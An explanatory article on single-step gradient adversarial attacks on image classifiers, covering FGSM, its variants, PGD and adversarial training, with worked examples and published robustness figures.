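# Single-step gradient attacks: why they are weak by modern standards and where they still succeed

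## What is a single-step gradient attack?

A single-step gradient attack alters an input to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The attacker computes once how the model's error responds to small changes in the input, then moves the input one step in the direction that should raise the error. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which three Google researchers published in 2014. FGSM is quick and simple but weak by present standards, because attacks that take many small steps expose errors that a single step misses. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values can change by small amounts, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

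### One loss, two gradients

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called weights and written together as θ. It takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as panda, gibbon and school bus. A loss function L(θ, x, y) gives a single number for how wrong this output is when the correct class is y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

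The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes when one quantity increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Lecture notes from MIT write training as minimising the loss over the weights, θ. The images stay fixed while the training program moves each weight a little against its slope, many thousands of times, until the loss is low.

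An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives one slope per pixel value. Moving the pixels along their slopes raises the loss. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* explains that the model has finished training, so only the image is left to change. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network from the loss, computes both this gradient and the weight gradient used in training, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

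### Adversarial examples, the budget and the attacker's access

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. Such alterations cause errors far more effectively than random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

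The usual measure of "slightly" is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one input value. Each pixel may move up or down by as much as ε regardless of the others, so the allowed images form a box around the original. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖∞ is the max norm, the size of the largest single change. Papers give ε either on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files or on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second.

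*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, based its argument for the max norm on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. In practice, researchers often allow much larger changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them after such a change.

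The threat model also specifies the attacker's access to the target model, which is white-box if the attacker can compute the model's gradients and black-box otherwise. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It says this is a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. It calls cases in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. FGSM needs the gradient, so it is a white-box attack. An attacker can still use it against a black-box target by running it on a different model and trying the resulting example on the target, which succeeds if the example transfers.

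### FGSM on three pixels

The whole method fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and sign replaces each slope by +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is exactly zero. Take an image of only three pixels on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8, and some invented slopes:

| Pixel | Original value | Slope of the loss | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
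|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +0.004 | +1 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 | 250 | +0.030 | +1 | 258 | 255 |
| 3 | 60 | −0.001 | −1 | 52 | 52 |

The slope at pixel 2 is thirty times as steep as the slope at pixel 3, yet both pixels move by 8 because the attack uses only the sign of each slope. The step takes pixel 2 to 258, above the 8-bit maximum of 255, so the attacker clips the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Clipping only moves a pixel back towards its original value, so the image stays within the budget.

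The predicted rise in loss is the sum of each pixel's slope times its change, which is 0.032 + 0.240 + 0.008 = 0.280 before clipping and 0.190 after. This sum also shows why FGSM uses the sign function. Each pixel contributes to the sum independently, and its contribution is largest when it moves the full ε in the direction of its slope. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no image in the box would have a higher loss than the one this produces. For a real network, the prediction is exact only for very small changes, and FGSM relies on it staying roughly right out to the edge of the box.

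The procedure does not check whether the network misclassifies the altered image, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call the output a "candidate" adversarial image in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. In the best-known success, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after one step with ε = 0.007.

### Other single steps

FGSM has several relatives that also compute one gradient and take one step. The L2-normalised step keeps the relative sizes of the slopes and fixes the length of the change as a whole:

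x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

The divisor is the gradient's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On the three pixels above, with ε = 8, the changes are about +1.1, +7.9 and −0.3 before clipping, so nearly all of the change is in pixel 2. Here ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. An FGSM step that moves all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by ε has a Euclidean length of 28ε, so a budget of 0.3 describes very different attacks in the two norms. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also lists a cruder version, the fast gradient value method, which uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. With a multiplier of 8, the steepest of the three invented slopes would move its pixel by only 0.24.

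An attacker may also want a particular wrong answer. For a chosen class t, the step becomes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The loss measures how far the output is from the target class t, and the minus sign makes the step lower it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent towards the point in the box that the model is most likely to assign to t. Kurakin and colleagues often set t to the class that the network rates least probable for the original image ("step l.l.", for least likely). They also tried a random target class ("step rnd."). Neither version uses the correct label, whereas plain FGSM uses it, or the model's own prediction if the attacker doesn't have the label.

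Once the attacker has fixed the target class, each of these steps always gives the same result for the same model and image. Some later methods first move the image to a random point in the box, then take the single step.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. Its update rule repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

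xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has left the box to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point in the box. The basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues used runs the same loop but starts from the original image.

PGD differs from FGSM mainly in that it computes a fresh gradient at every step. Suppose that in the three-pixel image the slope at pixel 1 turns negative once the other two pixels have moved a little. PGD then lowers pixel 1 again, whereas FGSM has already moved it to 128 based on the first gradient. The small steps add up to more than the budget, which leaves room for such corrections. Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and against 40 steps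 of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

The random start also gives PGD more chances to succeed. Runs from different points can end in different places, so an attacker can restart PGD many times and keep any run that fools the model. The largest version that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 2,000 gradients per image. FGSM is PGD with no random start and a single step of size ε from the original image.

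### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unmodified images. The resulting model has no defence against adversarial examples, and researchers call it undefended or non-robust. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the model as it learns and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state the two goals side by side, where E stands for the average over the data and δ for an alteration within the budget:

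- Standard training: minimise over θ the value of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]
- Adversarial training: minimise over θ the value of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker's problem is to find the inner maximum, but a deep network's loss has many separate peaks inside the box, so trainers use an attack's output in place of the true maximum. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, while PGD follows its curves but requires more computation. Recipes also differ in how many altered images they use. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked versions of each image equal weight, while Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in every batch. In both cases, the trainer has to keep making new examples because the weights change and old examples become outdated.

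To find out whether the training worked, a tester attacks every image in a test set and measures the model's robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly. This figure means little unless the attack and the budget are named. It is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the share of images for which no alteration within the budget produces an error. One error is enough to show that an image is vulnerable, but a correct answer shows only that one attempt failed. Checking every alteration is feasible only in toy cases. In whole pixel values, the three-pixel image has 4,046 allowed versions, which a computer could check, but an image of 784 pixels can have 17⁷⁸⁴, a number with 965 digits. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no error exists, though NIST names computational complexity as its limitation.

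Stronger attacks give a lower upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against PGD that classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 89.3%. On a test set of 10,000 digits, an evaluation using only FGSM would have counted about 630 more digits as correctly classified under attack than one using the strongest version of PGD.

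The gap can be much wider. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that tested its defence only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. When ε is above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then recover the original classes, so the reported accuracy was high only because FGSM failed to find attacks like this one.

### Where FGSM came from

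Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning, and NIST traces adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. Attacks on deep image networks began with the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues. They fixed the outcome, a chosen wrong label, rather than the size of the change as FGSM does, and looked for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They did this with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from a series of gradients. They also searched over the weighting, running a separate minimisation for each value they tried.

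The search worked on every image and network they studied, but it was slow, which became a problem when they tried to train on the results. A small network trained on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples got under 1.2% of MNIST test digits wrong, compared with 1.6% when using only weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting. But a year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that such training had been impractical at the time because its inner loop required computationally demanding optimisation.

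FGSM replaced that optimisation with one pass of backpropagation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for adversarial training and cut one type of network's error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version averaged 0.782% over five runs. The first benefit they reported was therefore better accuracy on clean images, with resistance to attack second. They also had a theoretical motive: they took the success of such a crude step as evidence that deep networks were too linear, whereas many researchers blamed adversarial examples on the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

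## Why can one gradient be enough to fool a network, and when is it not?

One gradient is enough when the slopes it gives stay roughly accurate across the whole box of allowed images. FGSM then reaches the image with the highest loss in the box, or comes close to it, in a single step. When the slopes change inside the box, the same step can fall far short of the highest loss, or even lower the loss.

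### Deriving the sign step

Write g for the gradient of the loss at the original image x, δ for the change to the image, and d for the number of input values. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ

where gᵀδ is the predicted rise from the three-pixel example, the sum of each slope times the change in its pixel. Each pixel contributes to it independently. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, which it reaches when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Over all the pixels this gives

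δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The L1 norm, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute slopes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that each way of measuring the budget has a matching ("dual") way of measuring the gradient. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the best move is along the gradient and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂. The L2-normalised step and FGSM therefore solve the same problem under different budgets.

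Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst change if the gradient is constant throughout the box of allowed changes.

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

One gradient is also enough under a weaker condition, that each pixel's slope keeps the same sign throughout the box, even if its size changes. Logistic regression meets this condition. It separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with a weighted sum of the pixels, s = wᵀx + b. Its cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), is curved, but the image affects the loss only through the margin ys, and the loss always falls as the margin grows. The gradient at every point in the box is therefore w times a number whose sign depends only on y.

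FGSM therefore gives δ = −εy · sign(w). This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any change in the box can. A correctly classified image is vulnerable if its margin is smaller than ε‖w‖₁, so a tester can compute this model's exact worst-case accuracy rather than just an upper bound. FGSM remains optimal with clipping, because each pixel still has its own separate range.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unmodified digits and 99% of them after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The attack adds one fixed pattern of pluses and minuses to every digit of one class and subtracts it from every digit of the other.

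### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the size of this effect to the number of inputs. If a model has n weights with an average absolute size of m, an FGSM step changes its score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 input values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the change is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. In logistic regression, a change of that size can cut the probability of the correct class from 70% to 47%.

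Suppose the attacker still moves every input by 8/255 but chooses each direction at random. Most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned change is about 55 times larger, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, even though both attacks change every pixel by the same amount.

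The same cancellation makes random noise a poor substitute for attacks in training. In a control experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with either +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples.

In the formula εmn, the aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, only if the average weight size, m, stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m usually shrinks as n grows, because standard practice gives a layer with more inputs smaller starting weights, in proportion to 1/√n, to keep the signal steady from layer to layer. The aligned change then grows as √n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, but the aligned change is only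 seven times as large. The researchers proved the √n rule for a wide class of untrained networks, almost regardless of architecture. It also held after training when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, although stronger adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found that adding pixels did not by itself make a linear classifier more vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave the model about 50 times as many inputs. At either size, making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. They argue that the score of the unmodified image grows along with the change in the score, so the ratio stays the same. The two results probably differ because a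 regularised linear model can shrink its weights as the copies of each pixel multiply, whereas a deep network's weights may keep much of their starting scale.

### Where the straight line fails

Curvature is the rate at which the slopes themselves change. Suppose that the second derivative of the loss lies between −β and β everywhere in the box and in every direction. The true change in the loss then differs from the straight-line prediction by at most half of β times the squared Euclidean length of δ. FGSM moves all d inputs by ε, so the squared length is ε²d:

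|L(x + δ) − L(x) − gᵀδ| ≤ ½βε²d

The predicted gain grows in proportion to ε, while the error bound grows in proportion to ε². Raising the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 therefore multiplies the predicted gain by 8 and the error bound by 64.

FGSM raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − ½βε²d, which is positive when ε is below twice the average absolute slope divided by β. No image in the box can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + ½βε²d, so a better attack can add at most βε²d to FGSM's gain. With a larger budget these guarantees become too weak to be useful, but FGSM can still succeed because curvature can also push the loss above the linear prediction.

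A loss with only two inputs, a and b, is enough to show a failure:

L(a, b) = 0.5a + 0.1b − ab

The attack starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0, and may move each input by up to ε = 1. The slopes at the start are 0.5 for a and 0.1 for b. Both are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). Extrapolating from these slopes gives a gain of 0.6, but the actual loss at (1, 1) is 0.5 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.4, lower than at the start.

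The slope for a is 0.5 − b and the slope for b is 0.1 − a. As soon as a passes 0.1, raising b lowers the loss. An attack that recomputes the gradient picks this up after its first step. Here are six sign steps of 0.25, with projection back into the box:

| Step | Slope for a | Slope for b | Point after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.10 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.0875 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.15 | (0.50, 0.00) | 0.2500 |
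| 3 | +0.50 | −0.40 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.5375 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.65 | (1.00, −0.50) | 0.9500 |
| 5 | +1.00 | −0.90 | (1.00, −0.75) | 1.1750 |
| 6 | +1.25 | −0.90 | (1.00, −1.00) | 1.4000 |

The final loss of 1.4 is the highest in the box. The function's curvature is at most 1 in any direction, so with d = 2 and ε = 1 the bound allows an error of 1. FGSM's error is exactly 1, the difference between the predicted +0.6 and the actual −0.4.

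How well FGSM does on this function depends on the budget. Up to ε = 0.1, it finds the point in the box with the highest loss. Between 0.1 and 0.6, it still raises the loss, but moving b the other way would raise it more. Above 0.6, it lowers the loss. Testing FGSM at one budget is therefore a poor guide to how it will do at a larger one.

### Networks made of straight pieces

The bound assumes that the slopes change smoothly, and in many networks they do not. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's class scores are linear functions of the image, so their second derivatives are zero. But the slopes jump wherever a unit switches, so setting β to zero would wrongly suggest that FGSM is nearly exact. Suppose that as one pixel changes, the loss rises with slope 1 for the first 2/255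 and then falls with slope −1. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. At ε = 8/255, FGSM's linear approximation gives a gain of 8/255, but the loss falls by 4/255.

Researchers avoid this problem by measuring how much the slopes change over a distance comparable to the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compute the gradient at two points a finite distance apart and divide the difference by that distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box. This "gradient alignment" is 1 for a perfectly straight loss and near 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. For an untrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, the alignment was 0.85.

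*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses γ, the largest gap between the true loss and the straight-line prediction anywhere in the box. A perturbation δ within the box then changes the loss by at most |gᵀδ| + γ. The bound needs no second derivative, so it also applies to piecewise linear networks. By the same argument as before, FGSM comes within 2γ of the highest loss in the box. Finding γ is a hard search problem, so the paper estimates it with 50 steps of PGD.

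A network with many kinks can still be nearly linear overall. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved this in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* for networks with random weights and a single output whose sign gives the class. With high probability, neither the size of the output nor the length of its gradient grows or shrinks with the number of inputs, d. The gradient also barely changes over distances much shorter than the length of the input, which is √d in their setup. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output. Relative to the input, that step shrinks as 1/√d, so for 3,072 inputs it is about 2%, up to a constant factor. In ReLU networks the gradient jumps at very small scales, but the jumps largely average out over the length of the step.

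In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that many small gradient steps find adversarial examples in random networks whose layers get narrower. Bubeck and colleagues later showed that one step is enough in much wider two-layer networks. Both results are for networks with random weights, but training can make the loss curve sharply, especially when it uses single-step adversarial examples.

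### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions explains why FGSM works and is also the main cause of adversarial examples. They noted that common networks are built from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When they moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the network's class scores followed nearly straight segments and its wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of ε, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny, scattered pockets. They also attacked a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model whose confidence fades as an image moves away from a learned centre. At ε = 0.25 it misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more linear network.

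"Linear" can mean here that the loss is steep, so a small change to the input has a large effect, or that it is straight, so the first gradient predicts that effect reliably. There is good evidence that steepness makes networks vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and found that, across all of them, vulnerability to PGD closely followed the average size of the gradient. Penalising large gradients also gave some protection against multi-step attacks. Their perturbation budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), and the error of a linear approximation, which grows with ε², matters least when the budget is that small.

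A loss that is close to linear in the input seems to protect a network. At a budget of 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy under FGSM for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so the first gradient often did not lead to the most damaging images. After extra training on adversarial examples, the loss was much less curved and the two figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The network had become harder to fool, and one step now did almost as well as 20. On ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found deviations from linearity about a hundred times smaller in robust models than in one with standard training.

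To test whether low curvature was a cause of robustness or just a side effect, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, not far below the 43.7% from adversarial training, although accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. One reason that reducing curvature helps is that upward curvature shortens the distance to an error. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to cause a mistake and has an initial slope of 1. If the loss is linear, it rises by that amount at a distance of 1, but with a second derivative of 4 in the same direction, it does so at 0.5.

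#### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin objected that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They trained a linear classifier on two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half. Pushing an image across the classifier's boundary turned the right half grey, and pushing it further produced a genuine member of the other class. They also argued that the changes that fool linear models on MNIST are visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, unlike the faint noise that fools deep networks on photographs.

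Their own explanation is that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and a classifier's boundary can separate the classes well on that sheet while tilting so far that it lies close to the sheet. For example, if two classes sit at +1 and −1 along one direction and hardly vary along a second, models with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) classify them equally well. The first model's boundary is 1 unit from each class, but the second's is only about 0.1 units away. In experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation allowed this tilt and strong regularisation reduced it.

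This account fits single-step attacks well. As *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) notes, the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so a step along it leaves the sheet by a short route. If the boundary is flat, one step is enough, although the error comes from the boundary's tilt rather than its flatness.

#### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this vulnerability to the data. Images contain faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Standard training uses these patterns because they improve accuracy. To test this, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with that class. Nearly all the new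 labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The figure was 43.7% when they chose each new label by a fixed rule from the old one, so that a network relying on the visible content would learn to give wrong answers.

These results are hard to explain if adversarial changes are meaningless quirks of one model. They do not show that all such changes work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint patterns are, because if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

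The theory leaves open how straight the path to such a pattern is, so it cannot be used to predict when one step will work. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated adversarial examples that exploit patterns in the data from "bugs" peculiar to one trained network, by checking whether the change also affected other networks trained in the same way. The bugs sat in sharply curved parts of the loss. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, by their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful examples at ε = 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. A single step seems better suited to exploiting data patterns than to finding bugs, but this is an inference, because all their examples came from 100 steps of PGD.

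#### No settled cause

Two recent papers offer newer explanations of why networks are vulnerable, and both say that there is no consensus on the cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In small models, reducing the overlap made the networks more robust, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class spread over only 10 to 20. Every image is then close to some image that the network would confidently put in another class. This explains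 why misclassified images are nearby, but not why the first gradient should point to them. The paper also says that the linear theory does not easily explain why attacks with many steps beat FGSM.

The linear explanation still shapes how some researchers use FGSM. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of how to alter data so that networks cannot learn usefully from it, treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a network is more linear. But the predicted gain in loss is ε‖g‖₁, so a network can also lose more accuracy simply because its loss is steeper. Gradient alignment is a better measure of linearity because it depends on the gradients' directions and not their lengths.

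## How often does one step succeed against models trained without a defence?

An undefended image classifier typically misclassifies between half and four-fifths of its test images after one FGSM step with a budget of 8/255. A well-chosen iterative attack with the same budget usually raises the error rate to nearly 100%. Published FGSM success rates vary much more widely, mainly because researchers used different budgets, datasets and models.

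### Early results on small images

Some of the highest success rates come from the earliest tests, by Goodfellow and colleagues. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, they attacked a softmax classifier, which is logistic regression extended to ten classes. It misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Random guessing would be wrong only 90% of the time, so the step was pushing digits away from their correct class as well as obscuring them. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

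The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with later ones because the researchers scaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5. An ε of 0.1 is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range. These figures also have no iterative attack to compare against, so they show that one step can work but not how often it fails where an iterative attack would succeed.

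Mądry and colleagues supplied that comparison three years later. On MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut the accuracy of a network with standard training from 99.2% to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they attacked two undefended residual networks (a common design for image classifiers), one with layers ten times as wide as the other:

| Network | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
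| Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |

FGSM made the wide network misclassify about two-thirds of the images it had originally classified correctly, and PGD about 96%. For at least 29% of the test images, FGSM failed to find an adversarial example that existed within the allowed perturbation range.

Mądry and colleagues also found a reason for such failures when they searched the box with many runs of PGD from random starting points. Some of the damaging changes had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, meaning they went against it overall, so no step along that gradient can reach them. Damaging changes also matched this gradient less well as they grew larger.

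### A longer step barely helps on ImageNet

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues put FGSM's error rate there at about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made a difference of only about six percentage points. They tested four attacks on undefended versions of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and measured these accuracies:

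| Attack | Unmodified images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The accuracies on unmodified images differ slightly because the researchers evaluated the networks at different points in training.

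Raising ε from 2 to 16 in FGSM lowered accuracy by only four points. The larger ε moves the image eight times as far along the same line, which helps the attack only if the model gives a wrong answer further along that line. If the loss were linear, it would rise eight times as much, and many more images should have crossed into a wrong class.

A longer step can undo a success. For the single step towards the least likely class, accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. The longer step must therefore have carried some images through a region where the model misclassified them and into one where it classified them correctly. The larger boxes did contain more adversarial examples, since accuracy under the iterative attack towards the least likely class fell from 23.3% to 0.7% over the same range.

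*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that a network's output along the straight line from an image to its FGSM version is made up of many linear pieces, and that FGSM directions tend to cross more pieces than random directions do. The paper goes too far in presenting this as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, because the changes in slope between pieces can largely average out, as they do in the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues. But a longer step crosses more pieces, so the slope can change more often.

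#### Why the basic iterative method did so much worse than the targeted one

In this study, the choice of loss mattered more than the number of gradients computed. Both iterative attacks in the table changed each pixel by 1 per step and took the same number of steps (20 at ε = 16), but one left an accuracy of 25.9% and the other 0.7%. At ε = 2 and ε = 4, the basic iterative method did slightly worse than a single step towards the least likely class.

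The top-5 accuracies suggest that the basic iterative method's failures were not simply due to too few steps. Top-5 accuracy accepts an answer if the correct class is among the network's five most probable. Under this attack at ε = 16, it was 28.8%, only 2.9 points above the ordinary accuracy. For nearly every image, then, the attack either pushed the correct class out of the top five or left it in first place. If the attack had simply needed more steps, the correct class should have been in second or third place for many images.

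Label smoothing may explain the failures. Kurakin and colleagues define the loss they attack as the one used in training, and their Inception v3 training included label smoothing by default. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class a little below 1, for example at 0.9, to discourage overconfidence. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, raising that probability further increases the loss, so an attack that increases the loss can make the network more certain of the right answer.

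An attack towards the least likely class avoids this problem, because that class starts with a probability near zero and its loss falls as the probability rises. This explanation is an inference from the published set-up and figures. It could also account for some of FGSM's failures, but not for the flat results of the single step towards the least likely class.

### How a large budget flatters the single step

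FGSM and PGD can look almost equally strong or very different on the same network, depending on the perturbation budget. In *Evasion Attacks*, a study designed for teaching, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both attacks on a small convolutional network that classified 98.63% of unmodified MNIST digits correctly. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
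|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

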